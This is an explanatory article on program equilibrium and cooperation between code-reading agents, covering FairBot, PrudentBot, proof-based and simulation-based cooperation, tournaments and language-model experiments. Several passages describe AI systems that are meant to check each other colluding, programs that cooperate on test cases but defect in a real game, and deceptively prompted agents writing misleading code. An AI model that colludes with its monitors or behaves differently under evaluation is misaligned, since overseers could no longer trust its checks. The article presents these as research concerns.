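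In the five-and-ten problem, the same theorem gave an agent a self-fulfilling proof that cost it money. Here the self-fulfilling proof benefits both players, because FairBot defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. CupodBot, a program with the opposite default, cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. The same four steps, with cooperation and defection swapped, show that two CupodBots defect against each other, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's.

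The argument depends only on what the programs do, so FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate. They can cooperate even when they use theories that contradict each other, such as when one uses PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent and the other uses PA with the added axiom that it isn't.

### What PrudentBot adds

Barasz and colleagues consider how FairBot plays against two simple programs, CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and DefectBot, which always defects. FairBot defects against DefectBot, as it should. But it cooperates with CooperateBot and gets a payoff of 2, when it could have gotten 3 by defecting. Their PrudentBot avoids this with a second test.

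```
PrudentBot(opponent):
  if PA proves "opponent(PrudentBot) = cooperate"
  and PA+1 proves "opponent(DefectBot) = defect": return "cooperate"
  else: return "defect"
```

PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs this axiom to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects only when it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, but PA would prove that DefectBot cooperates if PA were inconsistent, and PA can't prove its own consistency.

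Each row below gives the payoffs to the player who submits that program.

| Program submitted | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against CliqueBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against every opponent in the table. CooperateBot and FairBot both provably cooperate with PrudentBot, so to tell them apart it has to check how they treat a third program, DefectBot.

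Barasz and colleagues argue against seeing FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot as a virtue, as some readers may, because many things that nobody regards as a partner fit the description of CooperateBot. In their example, someone with a cold must decide whether to go out and infect her friends. The virus could "defect" by mutating into something that puts her in hospital, but it almost certainly won't, and she owes it nothing in return. The example is convincing for things that can't respond to a prediction. People may feel differently about a CooperateBot that someone wrote in the hope of fair treatment, but the payoffs should already include any concern the players have about that.

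### Proofs of limited length

FairBot's search never ends if no proof exists, so no one could run FairBot as defined. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) limits each proof to *k* characters. With this limit, the worry that two FairBots will wait for each other until their searches run out seems more serious, and Löb's original theorem doesn't settle it.

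Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Suppose a theory can prove, for every *k*, that a certain statement about *k* is true if it has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters. The theory then proves the statement for every *k* above some threshold, provided *f*(*k*) grows faster than the number of characters needed to encode and check, within the theory, a proof about as long as *k* written out in digits. The statement "two FairBots with limit *k* cooperate" qualifies, because the FairBots will find any proof of it that fits within their limit, and then cooperate. They therefore cooperate if *k* is large enough.

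The result extends to pairs of different programs under these conditions:

- Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate.
- Each searches up to its own limit plus an allowance that grows with the length of its opponent's code.
- The theory can check its own proofs without making them very much longer.
- Both limits are above a threshold.

If the work needed to check a proof is proportional to its length, an allowance of seven times the square of the opponent's length satisfies Critch's inequality. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) verified results of this kind with a computer proof checker. For one fully specified theory, they could bound the work of checking only by a polynomial of degree 16, but FairBot still cooperates with itself.

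These theorems show that a threshold exists, but not how high it is. Barasz and colleagues suspect that the computations may be intractably long. Duclaux and colleagues prove what their programs would do rather than run them, because the searches are impractical to run.

PrudentBot is harder to limit in this way. To cooperate with FairBot, it must prove that FairBot's search for a proof about DefectBot fails. If both programs have the same limit *k*, this proof must also fit within *k* characters, and nobody knows whether it can. Duclaux and colleagues show that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with a copy of itself if the proof fits, and defects against both if it doesn't.

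### Defecting against a program that cooperates

Critch imagines two FairBots that run on computers in separate rooms and print their choices at the same moment. Before the second prints anything, the first proves that the second will cooperate. The second's output therefore has no causal effect on the first, so it seems that the second could get 3 instead of 2 by printing "defect", which is the same reasoning as the dominance argument for two-boxing.

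Critch answers that no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates. FairBot cooperates only if it has a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and a sound theory cannot prove this about a program that defects. So the second FairBot doesn't give up a payoff of 3 by cooperating, because no program can get that payoff against FairBot.

A causal reasoner can make the same choice if the opponent will read the program it submits, because submitting FairBot then causes the other FairBot to cooperate. As in Retro Blackmail, it won't make that choice if the opponent is working from an earlier copy of the reasoner's code.

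Critch, Dennis and Russell, in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), proposed a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", which is a weaker claim than FairBot needs to prove. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other. A similar program defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and his coauthors expected it to cooperate with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that, with a large enough proof-search limit, it defects against every program. If it found a proof of the sentence, it would defect, and the sentence would be true because its condition, "I cooperate", would be false. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, and it is another spurious proof.

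### Simulation that comes to an end

Programs can also cooperate without proving anything. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids endless simulation by sometimes cooperating without looking at its opponent:

```
GroundedFairBot(opponent):
  with probability ε: return "cooperate"
  otherwise: return opponent(GroundedFairBot)
```

When two of these programs meet, the first may run the second, which may run the first again, and so on. Each run has a chance ε of ending the chain, so the chain ends with probability 1, after 1/ε runs on average (20 if ε is 0.05). The last program cooperates and every earlier one copies it, so both players cooperate.

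A player who submits DefectBot instead gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 2ε. This is less than 2 when ε is below one-half, so two GroundedFairBots form an equilibrium in that case. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a limit of two-thirds for payoffs that reward mutual cooperation more. Unlike FairBot, GroundedFairBot loses a little to DefectBot, because it cooperates with it with probability ε.

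Oesterheld's note also shows that GroundedFairBot and FairBot cooperate with each other. If FairBot cooperates, GroundedFairBot does too, either outright or by copying it. A proof that GroundedFairBot cooperates would make FairBot cooperate, which would make the proof's conclusion true, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. PrudentBot and GroundedFairBot also cooperate with each other if PrudentBot accepts an opponent that defects against DefectBot with probability 1 − ε instead of always. Two players can therefore choose quite different methods and still cooperate, although none of these programs reaches mutual cooperation with CliqueBot.

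The method has trouble with more than two players. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), point out that if each program simulates each of two others with probability 1 − ε, every simulation starts an average of 2 − 2ε new ones. When ε is below one-half, this average is greater than one, so the expected number of simulations grows at every level.

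### No best program, and too many equilibria

No program, including PrudentBot, does best against every opponent, because, as with predictors, someone can always write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except that program. Barasz and colleagues liken this to results by Luca Anderlini in 1990 and David Canning in 1992, who showed that optimal play is impossible in general for Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer) that can read each other's code.

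Barasz and colleagues describe several obstacles to finding a best program among those that, like FairBot and PrudentBot, act only on what they can prove about their opponents' behaviour. If two such programs ever act differently, a third program of the same kind cooperates with one and defects against the other. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. Another obstacle is that any program of this kind can reason only so far. If it defects against DefectBot, it will fail to cooperate with some version of FairBot that takes long enough to commit itself. Barasz and colleagues don't expect to meet a TrollBot in practice, and think PrudentBot may be good enough against the opponents that would arise naturally. This is plausible, but they offer no formal argument for it.

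Even if both players understand all this, they may not cooperate. Two DefectBots also form a program equilibrium, since nobody gains by cooperating with DefectBot. Rubinstein and Tennenholtz proved that program games have equilibria for a wide range of payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose one program always cooperates and the other cooperates 60 per cent of the time, but each defects if the other's text differs at all from the text the players agreed on. The first player gets 1.2 on average and the second gets 2.4. This is a bad deal for the first player, but switching to any other program would get them at most 1.

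Reading the other program's code therefore makes cooperation possible but does not determine which outcome the programs reach. Barasz and colleagues say that in games where the players disagree about which outcome is best, the counterparts of FairBot only turn the problem into one of coordination or bargaining. The players then face the same problem as in the game of demanding nine dollars out of ten.

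Duclaux and colleagues studied which equilibrium a population of programs would reach. They used eight programs, including FairBot under another name, and payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and −1 for its partner. The equilibria fall into three groups, in which both players cooperate always, 11 times in 18, or never. They then let programs meet at random, and those that earned more than average became more common. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation.

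All of the final populations included FairBot, usually alongside CooperateBot and a program that copies how its opponent treats CooperateBot. In a population of only CooperateBots and FairBots, a defector earns 3 from each CooperateBot and nothing from each FairBot, so it can't earn more than the others as long as FairBots make up at least a third of the population. The result depends somewhat on which programs take part. When Duclaux and colleagues added two more, one of which defects only against FairBot, 97.5 per cent of populations reached full cooperation.

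### Seeing only part of the code

Players often know something about each other without having the complete code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) studied programs that receive only a single number measuring how similar they are. Duclaux and colleagues consider a more general case, in which each program receives a probability for each program its opponent might be. It works out what it would do against each candidate and cooperates if the candidates it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α, so a higher α makes the program more cautious.

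Transparency here is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes. At 0 the programs learn nothing about their opponent, and at 1 they know which program they face. The information can fail to distinguish either programs that behave alike or programs whose code looks alike. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

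| Caution (α) | When similar behaviour is hard to tell apart | When similar code is hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In these experiments, every simulated population reached full cooperation at or above the threshold, and none did below it. At a transparency of 0.48, there is still about as much uncertainty as with three equally likely opponents, so cooperation doesn't require complete knowledge unless the programs are written to cooperate only when certain. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency.

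The exact thresholds apply only to these eight programs. They also assume one answer to the open question about the length of proofs, and under the other answer cooperation no longer has a single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues worry that AI systems meant to check one another could collude by cooperating, and they suggest controlling what such systems can learn about each other.

Their more general theorem doesn't depend on the choice of programs. If each player can always replace its program with another that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent, the program game has the same pure-strategy equilibrium outcomes as the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. For example, if the opponent sees only how a program behaves on a set of test cases, the program can cooperate on those and defect whenever it recognises a real game.

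### Writing code that others can verify

The meeting between FairBot and CupodBot shows that an agent preparing for such an opponent needs to do more than make itself cooperative. Critch, Dennis and Russell had left the outcome open, and Duclaux and colleagues settled it for their theory by symmetry. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other. The theory treats the two words alike, so the swap also turns every proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs therefore choose opposite acts when they meet. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

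CupodBot cooperates here only because its search for a proof of defection fails. FairBot has no proof within its limit that the search will fail, so it defects, and CupodBot gets the worst payoff in the game. If CupodBot's owner had submitted FairBot instead, both players would have got 2.

The most useful rewrite is therefore one that lets the other player verify the agent's good behaviour. CooperateBot is the easiest program to verify, but DefectBot and PrudentBot both take advantage of it, so the agent should also make its cooperation conditional. Keeping the relevant code short helps, because under Critch's theorem a longer program requires a longer search from its opponent. An agent could still reason in complicated ways about other matters, provided a short proof can show that this reasoning doesn't affect how it treats the opponent.

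The other player must also read the program that will actually run. Barasz and colleagues admit that a perfectly reliable exchange of source code is an artificial assumption. An agent that can show one program and run another, or secretly edit itself after the other player has read its code, can make the kind of undetectable change that rules out cooperation. To be trusted, it would have to give up that ability in a way the other player can check.

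## What have tests of programs, learning agents and language models found?

Strangers can't easily arrange a reliable exchange of source code, but a tournament organiser can guarantee one by collecting the programs and running every match. The LessWrong contributor AlexMennen ran such a tournament in 2013.

### Twenty-one programs that could read each other

Each entry was a function in Scheme, a dialect of the programming language Lisp, and played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against every other entry. In each round, it received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to cooperate or defect. A program that needed its own source code had to carry a copy inside itself, as a quine does. A program that crashed or ran out of time scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent scored as if the program had defected.

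According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the three highest scorers ignored their opponents' code and chose their moves at random. But each pair played only one round, so the scores depended heavily on luck. For example, three entries that cooperated with everyone scored 24, 26 and 28. A reader therefore ran the whole tournament another 100 times.

| Entrant | What the program did | Official score | Average of 100 reruns |
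|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random, about 80 per cent of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| rpglover64 | Chose at random with equal chances | 38 | 32.03 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Chose at random with equal chances | 36 | 32.48 |
| selbram | Simulated its opponent, then defected | 34 | 36.15 |
| Quinn | Defected against all but unconditional cooperators | 33 | 37.08 |

In the reruns, the official winner drops to third, and the two programs that in effect tossed a coin drop to sixth and seventh. Quinn's program comes first. It waited nine seconds before defecting, so an opponent that ran it twice to predict its move would run out of time and score nothing. Selbram's program was meant to copy its opponent's move if the opponent showed signs of simulating others properly. Selbram expected it to meet many such programs and cooperate with them, but in the official tournament it defected every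 time.

Defecting worked because few entries could recognise a defector. Of the programs that cooperated with selbram's program, all but two would always have cooperated with a program that only defects. One of them cooperated with selbram's because it found the word "quine" in the code. It would have cooperated with a plain defector because it would have found no suspicious words in the defector's code.

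One reader thought most entrants had found the problem too hard and submitted something simple, while the few who tried to solve it prepared for opponents as sophisticated as themselves. This explanation fits the scores well. The tournament therefore shows that it was hard to write a good code-reading program by hand, but it doesn't show that random play is better than reading code.

### Simulation as a built-in command

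A second tournament, announced in *Announcing the 2014 program equilibrium iterated PD tournament*, no longer let programs read their opponents' code. Instead, a program could run its opponent, choose what history of play the simulated opponent would see, and observe its move. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes this change as a response to the failures of 2013, since programs that simulate each other freely may never finish. With a ready-made simulator, entrants could set a time limit on each simulation and didn't have to analyse code.

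The organiser said the restriction was deliberate, and used the language Haskell because it made it easy to limit what the programs could do. Simulations were meant to be scarce, so that entrants had to make educated guesses. When a reader asked how an entry could tell a program that always cooperates from one that defects once in ten million rounds, the organiser replied that it couldn't. The restriction also ruled out programs like CliqueBot, which cooperate only with programs whose text matches their own, and the organiser accepted that the contest was probably not a program equilibrium tournament in the proper sense.

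Matches lasted 100 rounds. Mutual cooperation earned each program 3 points a round and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector got 5 and its partner nothing. Everyone knew which round was the last, so programs had an incentive to defect near the end. One participant described a program that uses simulation to defend against this. It cooperates until round 98, unless either program has defected, and then simulates its opponent's moves in rounds 99 and 100. If the opponent would defect in either, the program defects in all three remaining rounds. The opponent then gets at most 3 points from those rounds, instead of 9 from mutual cooperation, so it loses more by planning a late defection than it could gain.

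Eleven programs took part in the tournament. The organiser ran it 1,000 times, dropping the lower-scoring half after each stage, and the same three programs tied for first in 963 runs. All three used simulation to check whether an opponent would punish defection, and exploited those that wouldn't. The programmer who wrote one of the winners thought that tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's previous move, would have done about as well, so although prediction worked, it may not have added much. In a long match, reciprocity rewards cooperation even if neither program can predict the other.

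### Programs that language models write and read

Language models can now do much of the code reading that the entrants of 2013 could not. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave twelve models the code of 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They asked the models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers then ran the programs to check the answers.

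OpenAI's o4-mini did best. It was right 87.6 per cent of the time on the original code and 84.2 per cent after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was following the logic and not just recognising famous strategies by name. Reasoning step by step helped a great deal. It raised Mistral Small's score on the original code from 40.2 per cent, worse than a coin toss, to 79.7 per cent. Programs that use randomness were harder to predict.

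In Newcomb's problem, EDT recommends one-boxing if the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 per cent, so 88 per cent is far more than enough. But the models had an easier prediction to make, because the opponent in the question never varied. They didn't have to work out what two programs would do when each depends on the other, as two FairBots do.

In another experiment, agents built on the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each pair submitted programs ten times, and each time the programs played ten rounds. The programs received each other's code when they ran. Before writing each new program, an agent saw its opponent's previous program and the results so far. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

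The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains a point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses two points when the other player takes one.

In both games, the programs used the opponent's code most in the first submission and much less afterwards. By then the agents could study the opponent between submissions and build what they had learned into the next program, so the program had less to work out during play. The programs became simpler in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they settled on variants of tit-for-tat, but mostly became more complicated in the Coin Game. One agent with the deceptive instructions wrote a program that considered each possible move, worked out how a greedy opponent would reply, and chose the move with the best result.

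The deceptive agents tried to exploit others most often, and only they regularly used feints, meaning code that seems intended to mislead whoever reads it. Yet they didn't earn much more than their opponents. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences, and the others exploited them only moderately. Another language model, GPT-4o, classified the programs' strategies.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to calculate how a mixed population would change if successful types became more common. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type. They call these outcomes approximate program equilibria, but a program equilibrium requires that no other program would do better, and they compared only three types of agent. A single model also wrote all the programs, and its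 training data probably included a great deal about tit-for-tat.

### Strategies in plain English

Glass argues that if a language model is going to interpret the opponent's code, the players might as well describe their strategies in words instead. In his game, one player, the dictator, has 60 units and either splits them equally with the other player or keeps them all. Each strategy is a short document that both players can see. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, reads both documents and decides what the dictator's strategy implies. Each of nine strategies played against all nine, including itself, in both roles.

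| Strategy | Rule | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share with those who would share with me | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, but not with those who also share with exploiters | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat an unconditional cooperator | 57.65 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Never share | 40.43 |

The four strategies missing from the table scored between 52.9 and 56.3. Only the top three of the nine strategies were undominated, meaning that no other strategy did at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one.

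Glass scores a player who receives *v* units as ln(1 + *v*), so each extra unit adds less than the one before. Sharing therefore lowers the dictator's score by only ln 61 − ln 31, or about 0.68, and raises the recipient's by ln 31, or about 3.43. A strategy gains overall even if it shares five times for each additional opponent it persuades to share with it.

When Mirror plays against its own copy, its rule is circular, because it would be consistent with both copies sharing or both refusing. FairBot and CupodBot resolve the same circularity in opposite ways because they take different actions when they find no proof. In Glass's game, the interpreting model has to resolve the circularity, and it chose sharing. Of the 81 decisions, GPT-5.6 Sol matched Opus on 79 and Claude Fable 5 matched it on 78. This makes the scores less dependent on one interpreter, but all three models may lean towards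 cooperation for similar reasons, and a less cooperative interpreter could make Mirror refuse its own copy.

Glass concludes that a game with open strategies rewards functional decision theory and not causal decision theory, but the results support conditional cooperation without favouring either theory. A causal reasoner who took each decision separately would always keep the money, since sharing never pays in the round where it happens, and would finish last. But the players in this game choose documents, and a document affects how every later reader treats its author. A causal reasoner would take that into account and wouldn't write Selfish either, just as a two-boxer can write a one-boxing program for a predictor to read.

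### Learning from rewards alone

A learning agent may never see any code. It acts, receives a reward, and adjusts. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, use a small version of Newcomb's problem that shows how this can go wrong. The visible box holds $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. The agent one-boxes with some probability *p*, and a predictor with accuracy α reads *p* and forecasts one-boxing with probability

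*p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

Suppose the predictor is perfect, forecasting one-boxing exactly as often as the agent does it, and the agent is an ordinary learner that compares the average reward of each act. If the learner one-boxes 90 per cent of the time, the opaque box is full in 90 per cent of rounds. The learner then averages $9 when it one-boxes and $10 when it two-boxes, so it shifts towards two-boxing. At 50 per cent the averages are $5 and $6, so it shifts further. It ends up always two-boxing and earning $1 a round, when always one-boxing would have earned it $10.

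The learner's figures are correct at every stage, but it compares acts within one policy, when the reward depends mainly on the policy. Without reading its own code, it could avoid the trap by experimenting with policies as well as acts. For example, it could one-box for 100 rounds, two-box for the next 100, and compare the totals.

Aryal and colleagues built a different agent based on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of choice for agents whose hypotheses may all be wrong. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis a probability and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave some hypotheses without probabilities and choose the policy with the best worst-case result across them. Because it evaluates whole policies, it can take into account a predictor that reads them.

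In simulations of 1,000 rounds, this agent one-boxed when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55 and two-boxed when it was below. That is the right threshold when the large prize is ten times the small one. But the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. The experiment confirms that the program calculates correctly, but it did not test whether such an agent could discover from experience that someone is predicting it.

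Aryal and colleagues claim that their agent outperforms classical decision theories on Newcomb's problem. The agent does better than CDT, but they acknowledge that EDT also one-boxes. They object that EDT does so for the wrong reason and may fail in similar problems. They based the comparison on argument and didn't run a CDT or EDT agent.

They did run Bayesian learners, but in a game without a predictor. The learner repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, one of which wins more often. In risky worlds, that machine also has a small chance of losing the learner 1,000 points. Regret is how far a learner falls short of the best possible policy.

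| Worlds | Learner | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian that expects 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian that expects 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% safe | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 99% safe | Bayesian that expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent is much safer than a Bayesian agent that starts with badly wrong beliefs, but no better than one that starts with accurate beliefs. When nearly all worlds are safe, its caution leads to about a hundred times as much regret. These results are only indirectly relevant to predictor problems. An agent that doesn't know what a predictor rewards might want to guard against its own bad guesses, but preparing for the worst predictor could make it do much worse with ordinary ones.

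### What language models do when the other player is like them

Language models are trained on text that includes the arguments about Newcomb's problem, and the views they express on it seem to vary with their ability. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, cite Anthropic's evaluations of its model Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models favoured EDT more. Oesterheld and colleagues first reported this trend in 2025. These findings cover the views models express about decision theories, and a model that endorses one-boxing in a discussion might still choose differently in a game.

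Kundu and colleagues tested what nine models chose in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They told the models how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, and collected ten answers at each level. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

| Model | What it did as the similarity score rose |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Switched sharply from defecting to cooperating |
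| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Switched over several levels |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Also went from always defecting to always cooperating |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated up to 70 per cent of the time, at a score of 80, then not at all at higher scores |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Always defected |
| GPT-4o | Chose more or less at random throughout, cooperating slightly more often |

The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 per cent. Some models treated the score as the probability *s* that the other player would make the same choice, but they also needed an assumption about what that player would do otherwise. If it would do the opposite, cooperating is better when *s* is above 0.75, with the payoffs used earlier. If it would defect regardless, cooperating is worth 2*s* and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when *s* is above 0.5. Most of the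 models' answers assumed that it would defect, though a few assumed that it would do the opposite.

A second model searched the written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Concern for the model's own payoff appeared throughout, but concern for the total payoff was rare. The argument that similar reasoners will choose alike became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96 per cent of answers. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whose choice it couldn't affect, and so defected even at a score of 100 per cent, as a CDT agent would. The written reasoning matches the choices well here, though such reasoning doesn't always show what produced an answer.

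The models were much worse at telling whether the score meant anything. Their cooperation hardly changed whether the score came from a test of moral judgement, scientific knowledge or personality. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Some models also cooperated less when the prompt described the same information as a measure of difference.

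A similarity score should affect an evidential reasoner's choice only if it is evidence that the other player will make the same choice. Two models with similar personalities may still play the Prisoner's Dilemma differently. Kundu and colleagues mention a related study by Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026) in which models seem to have drawn this distinction better. The models' cooperation in that study varied with whether they expected the other player to share their reasoning, not with whether it was the same model.

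### Why having the weights is not self-knowledge

To judge whether another player will make the same choice, a model needs some idea of how it makes its own. Kundu and colleagues also let models read each other's answers and reasoning and rate how similar the other player was to them. The models consistently gave high ratings, and then cooperated more reliably than when they were given externally calculated scores. The high ratings may often have been right, since developers train many models on overlapping data. But if a model rates every partner as highly similar, its ratings don't help it tell which partners will match its choice.

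A model can have limited knowledge of itself even though it contains everything that determines its answers. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that control how it turns a text into a reply. The model uses them in every reply but doesn't receive them as something to read, much as people recognise faces without knowing what their neurons are doing.

Giving the model a file of its weights wouldn't help much. The programs that o4-mini read were written by people in a human-readable language, so a reader could follow the logic. A list of weights has no lines that specify when to cooperate. Calculating a reply from the weights amounts to running the model, and an agent can't finish simulating its entire deliberation in time to use the result.

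A model can still predict some of its choices by other means. Its training data may describe similar models, or it may have access to records of its earlier replies, but an outsider could use the same information. It can also simulate being asked a question and predict the answer it leans toward. An outsider can't do this without running the model, so if a model has any information about itself that outsiders lack, this is a likely source.

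Correctly predicting its own choices doesn't by itself show that a model knows something about itself that an observer would not. A fair test compares its predictions with those of a second model trained on many of the first model's replies. If the second model predicts equally well, the first has shown no such knowledge. The prediction and the choice should also come from separate conversations, because a model that has just said it will one-box may do so only to be consistent.

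In a predictor problem, the outsider may have a better method than either of these. Someone with a copy of the weights can ask the model the exact question a thousand times and count how often it one-boxes, without understanding the weights. The model itself has only the run in which it is choosing.
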